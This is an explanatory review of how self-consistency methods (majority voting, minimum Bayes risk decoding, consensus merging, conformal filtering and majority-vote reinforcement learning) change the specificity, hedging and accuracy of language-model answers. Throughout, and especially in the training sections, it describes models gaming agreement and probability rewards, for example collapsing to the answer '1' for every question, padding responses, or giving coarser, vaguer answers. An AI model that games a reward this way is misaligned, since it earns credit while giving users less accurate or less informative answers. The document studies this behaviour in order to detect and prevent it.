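Raters can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. The same two raters had marked as wrong many replies that only asked for clarification. A later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. In an audit of a self-consistency reward, that mistake could make a model look less accurate because it had started asking sensible questions.

Refusals should be counted separately from hedges because they often contain no hedging. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found none in the refusals it coded from 16 models. If training turned a model's hedged answers into flat refusals, its hedging rate would fall and it would appear more direct. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" would also miss some refusals. The Qwen models' non-compliance was implicit in 22–34% of their refusals. In 67% of its refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced something other than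 what the user had asked for.

A judge model can catch more of these replies if its instructions separate the categories. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses one five-point scale for hedging and another for refusal. The refusal scale runs from literal compliance through partial compliance to declining without offering an alternative. However, the paper's definition of hedging includes giving opposing arguments, so a balanced answer to a contested question would count as hedged. This is a particular problem with paired political prompts. For factual questions, a narrower definition based on expressed doubt is safer.

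*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes that earlier evaluations have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately. A test for vaguer or more evasive answers has to measure all three on the same replies, because rewarding agreement can reduce one while increasing another.

### Scoring truth together with information

A model could pass all the tests so far by giving decades instead of years, because its answers would still be true, direct and free of hedges. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has a version of this problem. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. But a model that answered every question with "No comment" would score 100%, because that reply counts as true.

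TruthfulQA also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning potentially relevant to the question. The TruthfulQA summary reproduced on downes.ca reports that 42% of the best model's answers were both false and informative, compared with 6% for people. Nearly all of the model's false answers could therefore mislead someone. The useful score is the share of answers that are both true and informative, because a model that always answers "No comment" would get zero.

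A test for relevance is too lenient to detect coarsening, though, since "the 1920s" is relevant to a question about when a cinema opened. Entailment works better. One statement entails another if it can't be true unless the other is true as well. "It opened in 1925" entails "It opened in the 1920s", but the decade doesn't entail the year. The evaluator strips out any hedges and compares the old answer to each question with the new one:

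- If only the old answer entails the new one, the answer has become coarser.
- If only the new answer entails the old one, it has become more specific.
- If each entails the other, the specificity hasn't changed.
- If neither entails the other, the two conflict or give different kinds of information, and the test can't rank them.

Suppose a run C never refuses and hedges exactly as the model did before training, but for 24 of the 60 questions it can answer, it now gives a decade where it used to give the correct year. If no answer has become more specific, net coarsening is 40%, which the hedging figures don't show. The count should cover only questions where the answers before and after training are both true. If the cinema opened in 1925, going from "1923" to "the 1920s" is also coarsening, but it replaces a false answer with a true one.

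Entailment can show whether an answer has become more or less specific, but not by how much, so a change from day to year counts the same as one from year to century. Graded scores also measure the size of the change. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, for instance, a correct year gets three times as many points as a correct century.

Long answers can omit important information, so measuring them requires a checklist. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models list the points that a good answer to each question should cover. Required points count for up to 0.8 of the coverage score, and optional points count for the rest once all the required ones are present. Wang, Yang and colleagues then trained two models with a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 for any other answer.

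| | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

That reward and the rule that forbids contradictions both give the model an incentive to leave sentences out, even though the reward is unrelated to agreement. A sentence the model leaves out can't be unsupported or conflict with anything.

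Counting facts is a poor substitute for the checklist. When the researchers added small bonuses for more supported sentences and for beating the original model's answer, Qwen's answers grew from 16.0 factual sentences to 19.9, but coverage, at 0.418, was still below its starting level. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a similar failure. Rewarding accuracy and detail improved both scores, partly because the model added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Its answers beat the original model's in only 36.9% of direct comparisons.

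### Whether the answer depends on the question

Giving the same answer to every prompt is the most extreme way to satisfy an agreement reward, and it can be hard to spot in a single reply. A common check during training is to measure the entropy of the responses to one prompt, but this misses a model whose responses vary in wording and would suit any prompt equally well. For example, the model might reply "Accounts differ", "The records are unclear" or "Historians disagree" regardless of what the user asked.

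*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's responses depend on its prompts. The test computes how probable each response would be under every prompt in a batch, then checks whether the prompt that produced the response gives it the highest probability. If the model ignores the prompt, a batch of 64 prompts will yield a correct match about 1/64 of the time, or 1.6%. Across the paper's experiments, a related measure of dependence correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation, between −0.11 and −0.14.

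They applied the test to the reasoning of AI agents trained to complete tasks, so those correlations aren't evidence about agreement rewards. But researchers could easily use the same test on models trained with agreement rewards, for instance to check the claim in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents trivial but consistent outputs.

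The test questions need different correct answers, since correctly answering "yes" to 40 questions would look like a failure. A high score also doesn't rule out evasion, because an answer like "Einstein's birth is a fascinating chapter in the history of science" is easy to match to its question but doesn't answer it.

### Whether stated doubt matches internal uncertainty

Split hedging compares the model's words with the facts. Another approach compares them with the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call the match between the two faithfulness. For an answer R that makes n claims A₁ to Aₙ, it is

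$$\text{faithfulness}(R)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{decisiveness}(A_i)-\text{confidence}(A_i)\,\big|$$

A claim's decisiveness is a judge model's estimate of the probability a reader would give the claim based only on the answer's wording. The evaluator measures confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and taking the share that don't contradict the claim.

The cinema model from earlier gave "1923" 40% of the time, "1925" 30% and "the 1920s" 30%. Only "1925" contradicts "1923", so its confidence in "1923" is 0.70. If it answers "The cinema opened in 1923" without hedging, decisiveness is 1 and faithfulness is 0.70. If it answers "I think it was 1923" and readers take that to mean it is about 70% sure, faithfulness is 1.

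To compare models, the researchers average faithfulness within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random. The tested models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and at best 0.70 when asked to hedge. Models told to give a coarser answer when unsure scored only 0.51 to 0.54. This may be partly because averaging across bands gives little credit for replacing a doubtful answer with a broader one the model is sure of.

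*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across 16 models and ten datasets. Average faithfulness scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple prompts for each dataset. Two methods designed to make confidence match accuracy lowered faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29. More elaborate prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also reports limited and inconsistent gains from asking models to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains them on faithfully hedged examples.

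This measure becomes unreliable after agreement training because its estimate of confidence is itself an agreement score. If an exact-match reward makes the cinema model say "1923" every time, its confidence becomes 1 and an unhedged "1923" counts as perfectly faithful, though the cinema opened in 1925. If a no-contradiction reward makes it say "the 1920s" every time, its confidence is also 1. Training can raise agreement by a large amount. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), training on the consensus of debates raised agreement between samples by up to 27.6 percentage points.

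One remedy is to save samples from the original model and use them to estimate confidence both before and after training. An unhedged "1923" would then still score 0.70. This version wrongly penalizes a model that has learned the date, so it should supplement split hedging, not replace it. Both versions also leave out replies that give no answer, so a model could improve its score by declining the questions it hedges badly. In the 2024 experiments, such replies rose from 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% when the prompt asked for hedges.

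### The experiment that would settle it

A search of arXiv found no study that measured hedging or specificity before and after training on an agreement reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They broke biographies and medical answers into separate claims, turned each claim into a question and sampled 20 answers to each question. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. They then trained models to prefer whichever response had the higher average score, and counted correct and incorrect facts.

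Training Llama 1 with an agreement score reduced incorrect facts in its biographies from 12.2 to 2.9 per response, but also reduced correct facts from 13.8 to 10.6. When the same training used scores from checking claims against Wikipedia, correct facts rose to 14.8, which suggests that the agreement score caused the loss. In medical answers, however, correct facts rose from 10.8 to 12.3 under the agreement score.

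The number of correct facts also fell slightly in both tests on Llama 2 and rose in both tests on its chat version. But all the samples used for scoring came from Llama 1, so only the Llama 1 results involve self-consistency, and there the number rose in one test and fell in the other. Counting facts also wouldn't detect a change from "born in 1951" to "born in the 1950s".

A proper test would train copies of one model on the same questions, with the same number of rollouts and the same KL penalty, and vary only the reward. The reward would have four agreement settings (none, exact match, absence of contradiction and same information), each tested with and without a term for accuracy, for a total of eight arms. The arm with neither agreement nor accuracy could be trained on random rewards to show the effect of the training procedure itself. No arm should include a reward learned from human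 preferences, because that can change hedging independently of the agreement reward.

The grader for the accuracy term should require the exact year, because the term does nothing to discourage coarser answers if "the 1920s" counts as a full answer. Each arm also needs several runs, because sampling noise early in training can determine which answer the model settles on. The arms should be compared at similar forced accuracy as well as after the same number of steps.

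The test set also needs enough questions to detect a change in hedging. Suppose the model hedges on 11% of the questions it gets right. Detecting a rise to 16% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 730 such questions per arm, if the arms are treated as independent samples. At 60% forced accuracy, the test set needs roughly 1,200 questions. Using the same questions in every arm usually reduces this number. Many of them should be questions on which the model's original samples conflict, because a no-contradiction reward gives vague answers the largest advantage there.

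| Agreement reward | Expected without the accuracy term | Expected with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No consistent change in hedging or specificity | Better forced accuracy; little reason to hedge if only a specific answer earns credit |
| Exact match | Fewer hedges, with common mistakes becoming firmer | Fewer hedges, with some common mistakes corrected |
| Absence of contradiction | More hedges, refusals and coarse answers | Less vagueness if only a specific answer earns credit |
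| Same information | Much like exact match, after merging different wordings | Much like exact match with the accuracy term |

If the no-contradiction arms were no vaguer than the arms without an agreement reward, at equal accuracy and with enough questions to detect a difference, there would be much less reason to worry about overly conservative answers. If the exact-match arms became vaguer, the simple account of which answers this reward favours would be incomplete.

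## Selecting the answer that most samples agree on

Selecting an answer by agreement, without any training, can hardly make short answers vague. For longer answers, the effect depends on how the method measures agreement, and some methods make answers broader on purpose.

### Counting short answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. It has four steps:

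1. Sample many responses to the same question (40 in their main experiments).
2. Extract the final answer from each one, for instance the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. Count how often each answer occurs.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% when it gave a single response, always choosing the most probable next token, and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that response made almost no difference (74.1%). The method is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

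How much the vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. The table gives the chance that the vote returns the right answer for three imaginary models, with ties broken at random.

| The model's answers | 1 sample | 5 samples | 41 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 68% | 90% |
| Right 40% of the time, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | 32% | 10% |
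| Right 40% of the time, six wrong answers 10% each | 40% | 60% | 99% |

Real models often resemble the last row. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 responses by a small Llama model to each of 500 competition maths problems. A single response was right about 27% of the time, and the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. More than half of the responses were right on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the errors were scattered. At least one response was right on 88% of the problems, so on 43% of them the model produced the correct answer but the vote selected a different one.

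Reasoning models may give less varied wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This moves a model from the last row of the table toward the middle one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models on hard science questions, voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on most of the problems. Users could not identify which problems to vote on from either the size of the majority or the model's token-level uncertainty.

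### What the majority answer is optimal for

There is a simple argument for returning the majority answer. Suppose all errors cost the same and the model's probabilities are the best estimate available. Answer *a* then has an expected cost of 1 − pₐ, so the most probable answer costs least. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, also work out roughly how many samples it takes to identify that answer under their stopping rule. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the user accepts a chance ε of picking the wrong leader, the number is

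$$N\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The cinema model answers "1923" 40% of the time and the next most common answers 30% each, so setting ε at 10% requires about 320 samples. Those samples would show that "1923" is the model's most common answer, but it is wrong, because the cinema opened in 1925.

This argument has no bearing on vagueness, because it is about minimising mismatches between answers rather than false statements. If only false statements were penalised, "the 1920s" would be a better answer than either year, and "some time in the past" would be just as good as "the 1920s". Vagueness is hardly an issue in maths, because the extraction step discards any doubt the model expressed around the number, and a sum has no natural vaguer answer, as a year has its decade. The success of voting on maths problems is therefore weak evidence about how agreement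 affects prose.

Wang and colleagues limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggested that it could extend to open text with a measure of consistency, such as "whether two answers agree or contradict each other". If answers counted as consistent whenever they didn't contradict each other, this measure would favour vague answers more than any other.

### Why the most probable reply is often a dull one

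Whole replies seldom match word for word, and the ones that do are mostly stock phrases. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) describes an early neural dialogue model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked replies were nearly all variants of "I don't know". That phrase appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences, but it ranked highest because each informative reply was far rarer.

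The remedy was to score a reply by mutual information, which measures how much the reply and the message depend on each other. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 2% after a certain question and 1% after an average message, while "At the Odeon" has 0.5% and 0.001%. The stock reply is four times as probable after the question, but the specific one scores higher because the question multiplies its probability by 500 and only doubles that of the stock reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains the same point in reverse, saying that nobody could guess the question from "I don't know" because that reply can follow almost anything.

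Those systems were much weaker than current models, and they chose the most probable reply instead of taking a vote. But with enough samples, a vote that counts exact matches between whole replies also selects the most probable reply, so it would have the same weakness.

### Letting a model choose the most consistent response

Universal self-consistency selects a response without counting matching answers. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. If the responses are lists and no two are identical, for example, the model can pick the list whose items recur most often in the others.

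They tested this on TruthfulQA, which scores answers separately for truth and informativeness. For PaLM 2-L, truthfulness rose from 62.9% for a randomly chosen sample to 67.7% for the selected answer, and informativeness rose from 94.6% to 99.0%. For GPT-3.5, truthfulness rose from 80.6% to 82.5% and informativeness barely changed (99.3% to 99.6%). So selecting for consistency did not favour "No comment", though the informativeness score can't detect coarsening.

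A test on summaries gives more reason for concern that selecting for consistency loses detail. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, overlap with human-written summaries (ROUGE-1) rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television episodes. The most consistent summaries apparently covered less of what people thought important than the most detailed ones did.

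The method also depends on the model's ability to compare many texts at once. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses went from eight to 16. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) replaced the model's judgement with learned summaries of each response and did better on average across 11 benchmarks. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) uses agreement to write a new answer. It places a different earlier response before each copy of the prompt, then chooses each new token by combining the predictions from all the copies.

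### Returning the most typical sample

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a much older technique, returns the sample that is on average most similar to the others. With N samples and a similarity measure u, the choice is

$$\hat y=\underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u\big(y,\,y^{(j)}\big)$$

where y ranges over the samples themselves. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the majority vote, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that several other recent methods are special cases too.

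The choice of u determines whether the method favours short or long responses. Suppose a model writes four biographies of the same person. One states four facts. The other three each state the same four facts, plus four that appear in none of the other biographies.

| Similarity measure | Short biography | Each long biography | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the candidate's facts found in the other text | 1.00 | 0.50 | Short |
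| Share of the other text's facts found in the candidate | 0.50 | 0.67 | Long |
| Balance of the two (F1) | 0.67 | 0.56 | Short |

The first measure penalises every detail that other samples lack, even if it is true, while the second never penalises added details. The balanced measure still favours the short biography here because the long biographies each add different facts. If they had shared their extra facts, it would have favoured one of them instead.

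The effect also varies with how similarity is measured. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), Wu, Fernandes and colleagues chose among 30 responses from each of five Llama models and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. When a judge model measured similarity, the average win rate rose by 3.6 percentage points over a single response. Using word overlap raised it by 1.3 points. Using similarity between embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, lowered it by 1.4 points and tended to select longer responses. Always choosing the longest response lowered the win rate by 3.5 points, so greater length was not a sign of quality.

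Machine translation systems were known to produce text that was too short and to overuse common words. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that minimum Bayes risk decoding still had biases in length and word frequency, and they traced these to the similarity measures used to compare translations. A preference for common words is fairly close to blandness, although common words can be specific.

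Averaging also works badly when the samples are of different kinds, such as answers and questions back to the user. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) built test sets in which responses varied in this way. In more than half of the cases, the standard method failed to pick the best representative of any one kind. One fix that helped was grouping similar responses before comparing them.

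Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, also group the responses first, then return the one nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with choosing at random, this improved maths scores by up to 17 points and code scores by up to 4, but summaries by only about one ROUGE-1 point. Agreement seems to be a less useful guide when there are many good ways to respond.

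### Merging the parts that samples share

A selected sample keeps all its details, including the wrong ones. Other methods break the samples up and assemble a new answer from the parts that recur. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) splits responses into sentences, groups those with the same meaning and merges the groups that recur. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller pieces of text. Its consensus decoding method lines up the responses, keeps each passage whose meaning appears in a large enough share of them, and uses a second model to repair the grammar. The method gives no answer if only fragments are left.

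They compared these approaches on biographies of 100 people, with five samples each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Method | True facts per response | False facts per response | Share of people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 19.5 | 8.0 | 96% |
| Atomic self-consistency, looser threshold | 18.8 | 6.1 | 97% |
| Atomic self-consistency, stricter threshold | 12.9 | 3.0 | 88% |
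| Consensus decoding, 30% threshold | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Consensus decoding, 50% threshold | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |

Returning the most typical biography lost no detail but removed few errors. Consensus decoding at the 30% threshold gave more true facts than the average sample because it could combine facts from different responses. At 50%, false facts fell by 65% and true facts by 9%, and the method declined to answer more often. Requiring agreement therefore doesn't have to make long answers less detailed, but a strict requirement does. In a smaller test with ten samples, raising the threshold from 10% to 70% reduced true facts from 25.4 to 13.7 and false facts from 22.4 to 2.3.

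The refusals were mostly well placed, so they were closer to calibrated hedging than to evasion. For people about whom the 30% threshold produced no answer, only 31% of the facts in the original responses were true, compared with 68% overall.

One of their examples shows that merging can keep a false claim when most samples repeat it. Five biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different birth dates, all false, so none had enough support to be kept. But four of the five also said, falsely, that he started out in Spartak Moscow's youth system, and a 50% threshold would keep that claim.

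Filtering claims by frequency can also leave a merged answer less hedged than it should be. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), which combines long research answers from several models, says that a detail found in only one answer can be decisive and that claims have to keep their qualifications. If three answers give a market estimate and only one mentions that the estimate covers a broader industry, a frequency filter could keep the number and drop the warning.

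### Broadening an answer on purpose

Pavlyuchenko was born on 15 December 1981, and four of the five samples had the year right, so dropping his birth date wastes information. Response aggregation is meant to keep such partial knowledge. In Yona's version, a model samples several answers, and a second prompt is used to find what they have in common. Dates that differ only in the day and month are reduced to the year, as in the Einstein example. If the samples share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know".

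This is the clearest demonstration that selecting for agreement can make answers vaguer, because the method is designed to do so. The test scored answers to about 12,000 questions on accuracy, at any level of detail, and on informativeness. For the medium-sized PaLM 2 model, aggregation reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but it left 20% of questions unanswered, compared with 7% for aggregation. Aggregation gave a broad but correct answer to 20% of questions, up from 5%. Average informativeness also rose, because broad answers received some credit and wrong answers received none.

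However, the same figures imply that fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% of the total to about 37%. On some questions that the model had been getting exactly right, aggregation gave a broader answer or none, which is the harmful kind of coarsening. Drawing more samples, or more varied ones, makes this more likely, because one stray sample can remove a detail that all the others share. For Pavlyuchenko's birth, the fifth sample said 1982, so all the samples agree only on "the early 1980s". The rule that Ellinger and Groh used for training requires 80% agreement, so it would have kept "1981".

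Whether broadening is right depends on the value of the broad answer and the cost of an error. Suppose a correct specific answer scores 1, a correct broad answer scores w and an error scores −c. If the model is sure of the broad answer and has probability p of getting the specific one right, it should be specific only when

$$p>\frac{w+c}{1+c}$$

Ellinger and Groh's threshold of roughly 77% for giving a full date corresponds to a w of about 0.54 and a c of 1. With no penalty for errors, it would fall to about 54%. The formula also shows that broadening an answer is pointless when w is zero, as it is for "Earth" as an answer to where somebody was born. That answer is correct, but anyone could give it without knowing the person.

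Guessing is harder to rule out. When broad answers counted as correct, accuracy held up even for obscure people and places. Yona takes this as a sign that the model has coarse knowledge of them, but a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. An evaluator who gives credit for broad answers should check how often the model could guess them from the wording of the question alone.

### Backing off until the error rate is low enough

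In the methods so far, the developer picks a threshold and finds out afterwards how many errors get through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), by Mohri and Hashimoto, lets the developer choose the error rate first. The method splits a response into claims and gives each one a confidence score, which can be the share of other samples that support it. A set of calibration questions with known answers then determines how high a claim's score must be for it to stay in the response.

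Suppose there are 100 calibration questions and the target error rate is 10%. For each question, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from the response. The developer then uses the 91st lowest of these 100 cut-offs. On a new question of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that all the claims that pass this cut-off are true.

The guarantee covers only truth, so deleting everything would satisfy any target. With weak confidence scores, the method has to delete a lot to reach a demanding target. The 90% is also an average over questions, so errors could be much more common than average in responses about obscure people and less common in responses to easier questions.

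Deleting claims causes a further problem in reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If the filter removes step three of a proof, step four may be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms, combining a target error rate with the idea behind response aggregation. On two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the rewritten answers were true more often as they became less specific. For Pavlyuchenko's birth date, rewriting could still give the reader the year, which deletion would remove. The risk is that a reader who sees "born in 1981" can't tell whether the model was unsure of the day or left it out for another reason.

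## Training on agreement between samples

Developers can also train a model by sampling several responses to each question and rewarding those that give the majority answer. On maths problems, this usually raises accuracy at first, but long training often ends with the model giving the same answer to every question. The answers become more uniform without becoming vaguer, but these experiments gave the models almost no way to be vague, so they don't show what would happen if "I don't know" could be the majority answer.

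### Using the majority answer as the label

Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally rewards a response if its final answer matches the known correct one. Majority-vote training replaces the correct answer with a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, do this in four steps, which they repeat throughout training:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample several responses to each from the current model.
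2. Extract the final answer from each response and find the most common one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model so that the rewarded responses become more likely.

Suppose eight rollouts on the cinema question give "1923" four times, "1925" three times and "the 1920s" once. The vote makes "1923" the label, although the cinema opened in 1925. Subtracting the average reward of the other seven rollouts gives each "1923" a credit of +0.57 and every other answer −0.57, so the correct year is penalized as much as the vague answer. If the reward were instead the share of other rollouts that match, the credits would be +0.12 for "1923", −0.04 for "1925" and −0.37 for "the 1920s", so a close runner-up like "1925" would be penalized much less than under voting.

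The main alternatives each change one part of this procedure. Test-time reinforcement learning keeps the reward but trains on the test questions, without their answers. Self-consistency preference optimization uses the votes to pair a response that has a common answer with one that has a rare answer, and trains the model to prefer the first. Shafayat and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind typically ran for only one or a few rounds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a method called EMPO, which groups answers by meaning and rewards each response according to the size of its group. This is close to the same-information rule.

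Confidence and entropy rewards score a response by the model's own probabilities, so they need no vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four of these rewards with majority voting on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked maths answers.) Accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried, but the rewards failed in different ways.

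| Reward | What scores highly | What long training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Gradual loss of accuracy, after smaller gains |
| Token-level entropy | Narrowly spread predictions at each token | Repetitive padding |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive padding |
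| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |

Arithmetic explains the last two rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has one of 0.00003, so rewarding total probability favors shorter responses. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that advantage but can reward padding. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have an average log-probability of −0.36, and adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.04.

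The probability reward is probably the riskiest of the five for prose, because it trains a model toward its most probable whole reply, which in early dialogue models was usually some form of "I don't know". He et al. tested it only on maths, where short responses were a problem because they left out the reasoning a model needs to reach the answer.

### Early gains, then one answer for everything

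Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for maths, on 16 questions per step, with 32 rollouts per question and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. They tested it on three sets of American competition problems that were not in its training data (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers.

| Training questions | Number | Result of majority-vote training |
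|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched the peak of training on correct answers; collapsed after more than two passes |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched the peak of training on correct answers |
| DAPO, mostly competition problems | 17,398 | Reached about 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers, peaked around steps 400 to 600, then collapsed |

At its peak, the model's accuracy was about double its starting level on all three training sets, even though the method uses no correct answers. But on DAPO, accuracy began falling before the model had seen every question once, which takes about 1,090 steps. The copy trained on correct answers kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

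When accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with near-random text followed by the answer 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1 instead of the correct answer, 8.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same outcome for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model's reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Over the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 to almost every question. That was correct for about 2.4% of the questions, which accounts for its remaining accuracy.

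Shafayat and colleagues argue that this behaviour maximises the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer gets full marks. Every rollout's advantage is then zero, so the reward doesn't move the model away from that answer.

A model that solved every problem correctly would score just as well, so the argument doesn't prove that training must end in a constant answer. But the constant answer is easier to learn, because one habit works for every question, including new ones. This may be why the collapse came sooner on DAPO, whose problems are harder than those in MATH. It would also explain why training on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024 caused no collapse. The model settled on one answer for each question, so its reward could hardly rise further, and its accuracy stayed high.

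Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of questions with known answers was enough to show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy. A model that always says 1 then earns a reward only on the few questions whose stored label is 1, but any wrong majority in the stored labels stays wrong.
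- **Using easier questions.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's majorities were largest, a choice that requires no correct answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that of training on correct answers with the full dataset.

### What the reward strengthens

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse as sharpening, meaning that training makes the model more certain of what it already tends to say. Suppose the majority answer stays the same, the model starts out giving it with probability p, and the KL penalty has strength β. The probability that gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

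$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

The cinema model says "1923" 40% of the time. Training with β = 1 raises that to 64%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 99.99%. Practical penalties are far weaker than either. He et al. tested β = 0.005 and found that it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull the model back and forth. Based on the formula, a simpler reason may be that such a small penalty hardly restricts the model. A developer who relies on the KL penalty to prevent trivial answers should therefore check its strength.

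Drawing more rollouts doesn't help either. In their tests, training with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and training with 16 within 220, while training with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data, about 270 steps. More votes make the label more stable, but not more accurate. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that a vote of m samples misses the model's likelier answer with a probability of at most

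$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

where ρ is the model's probability of being right. If ρ is 40%, the correct answer wins at most 28% of votes with 64 samples and at most 0.6% with 256.

To see sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

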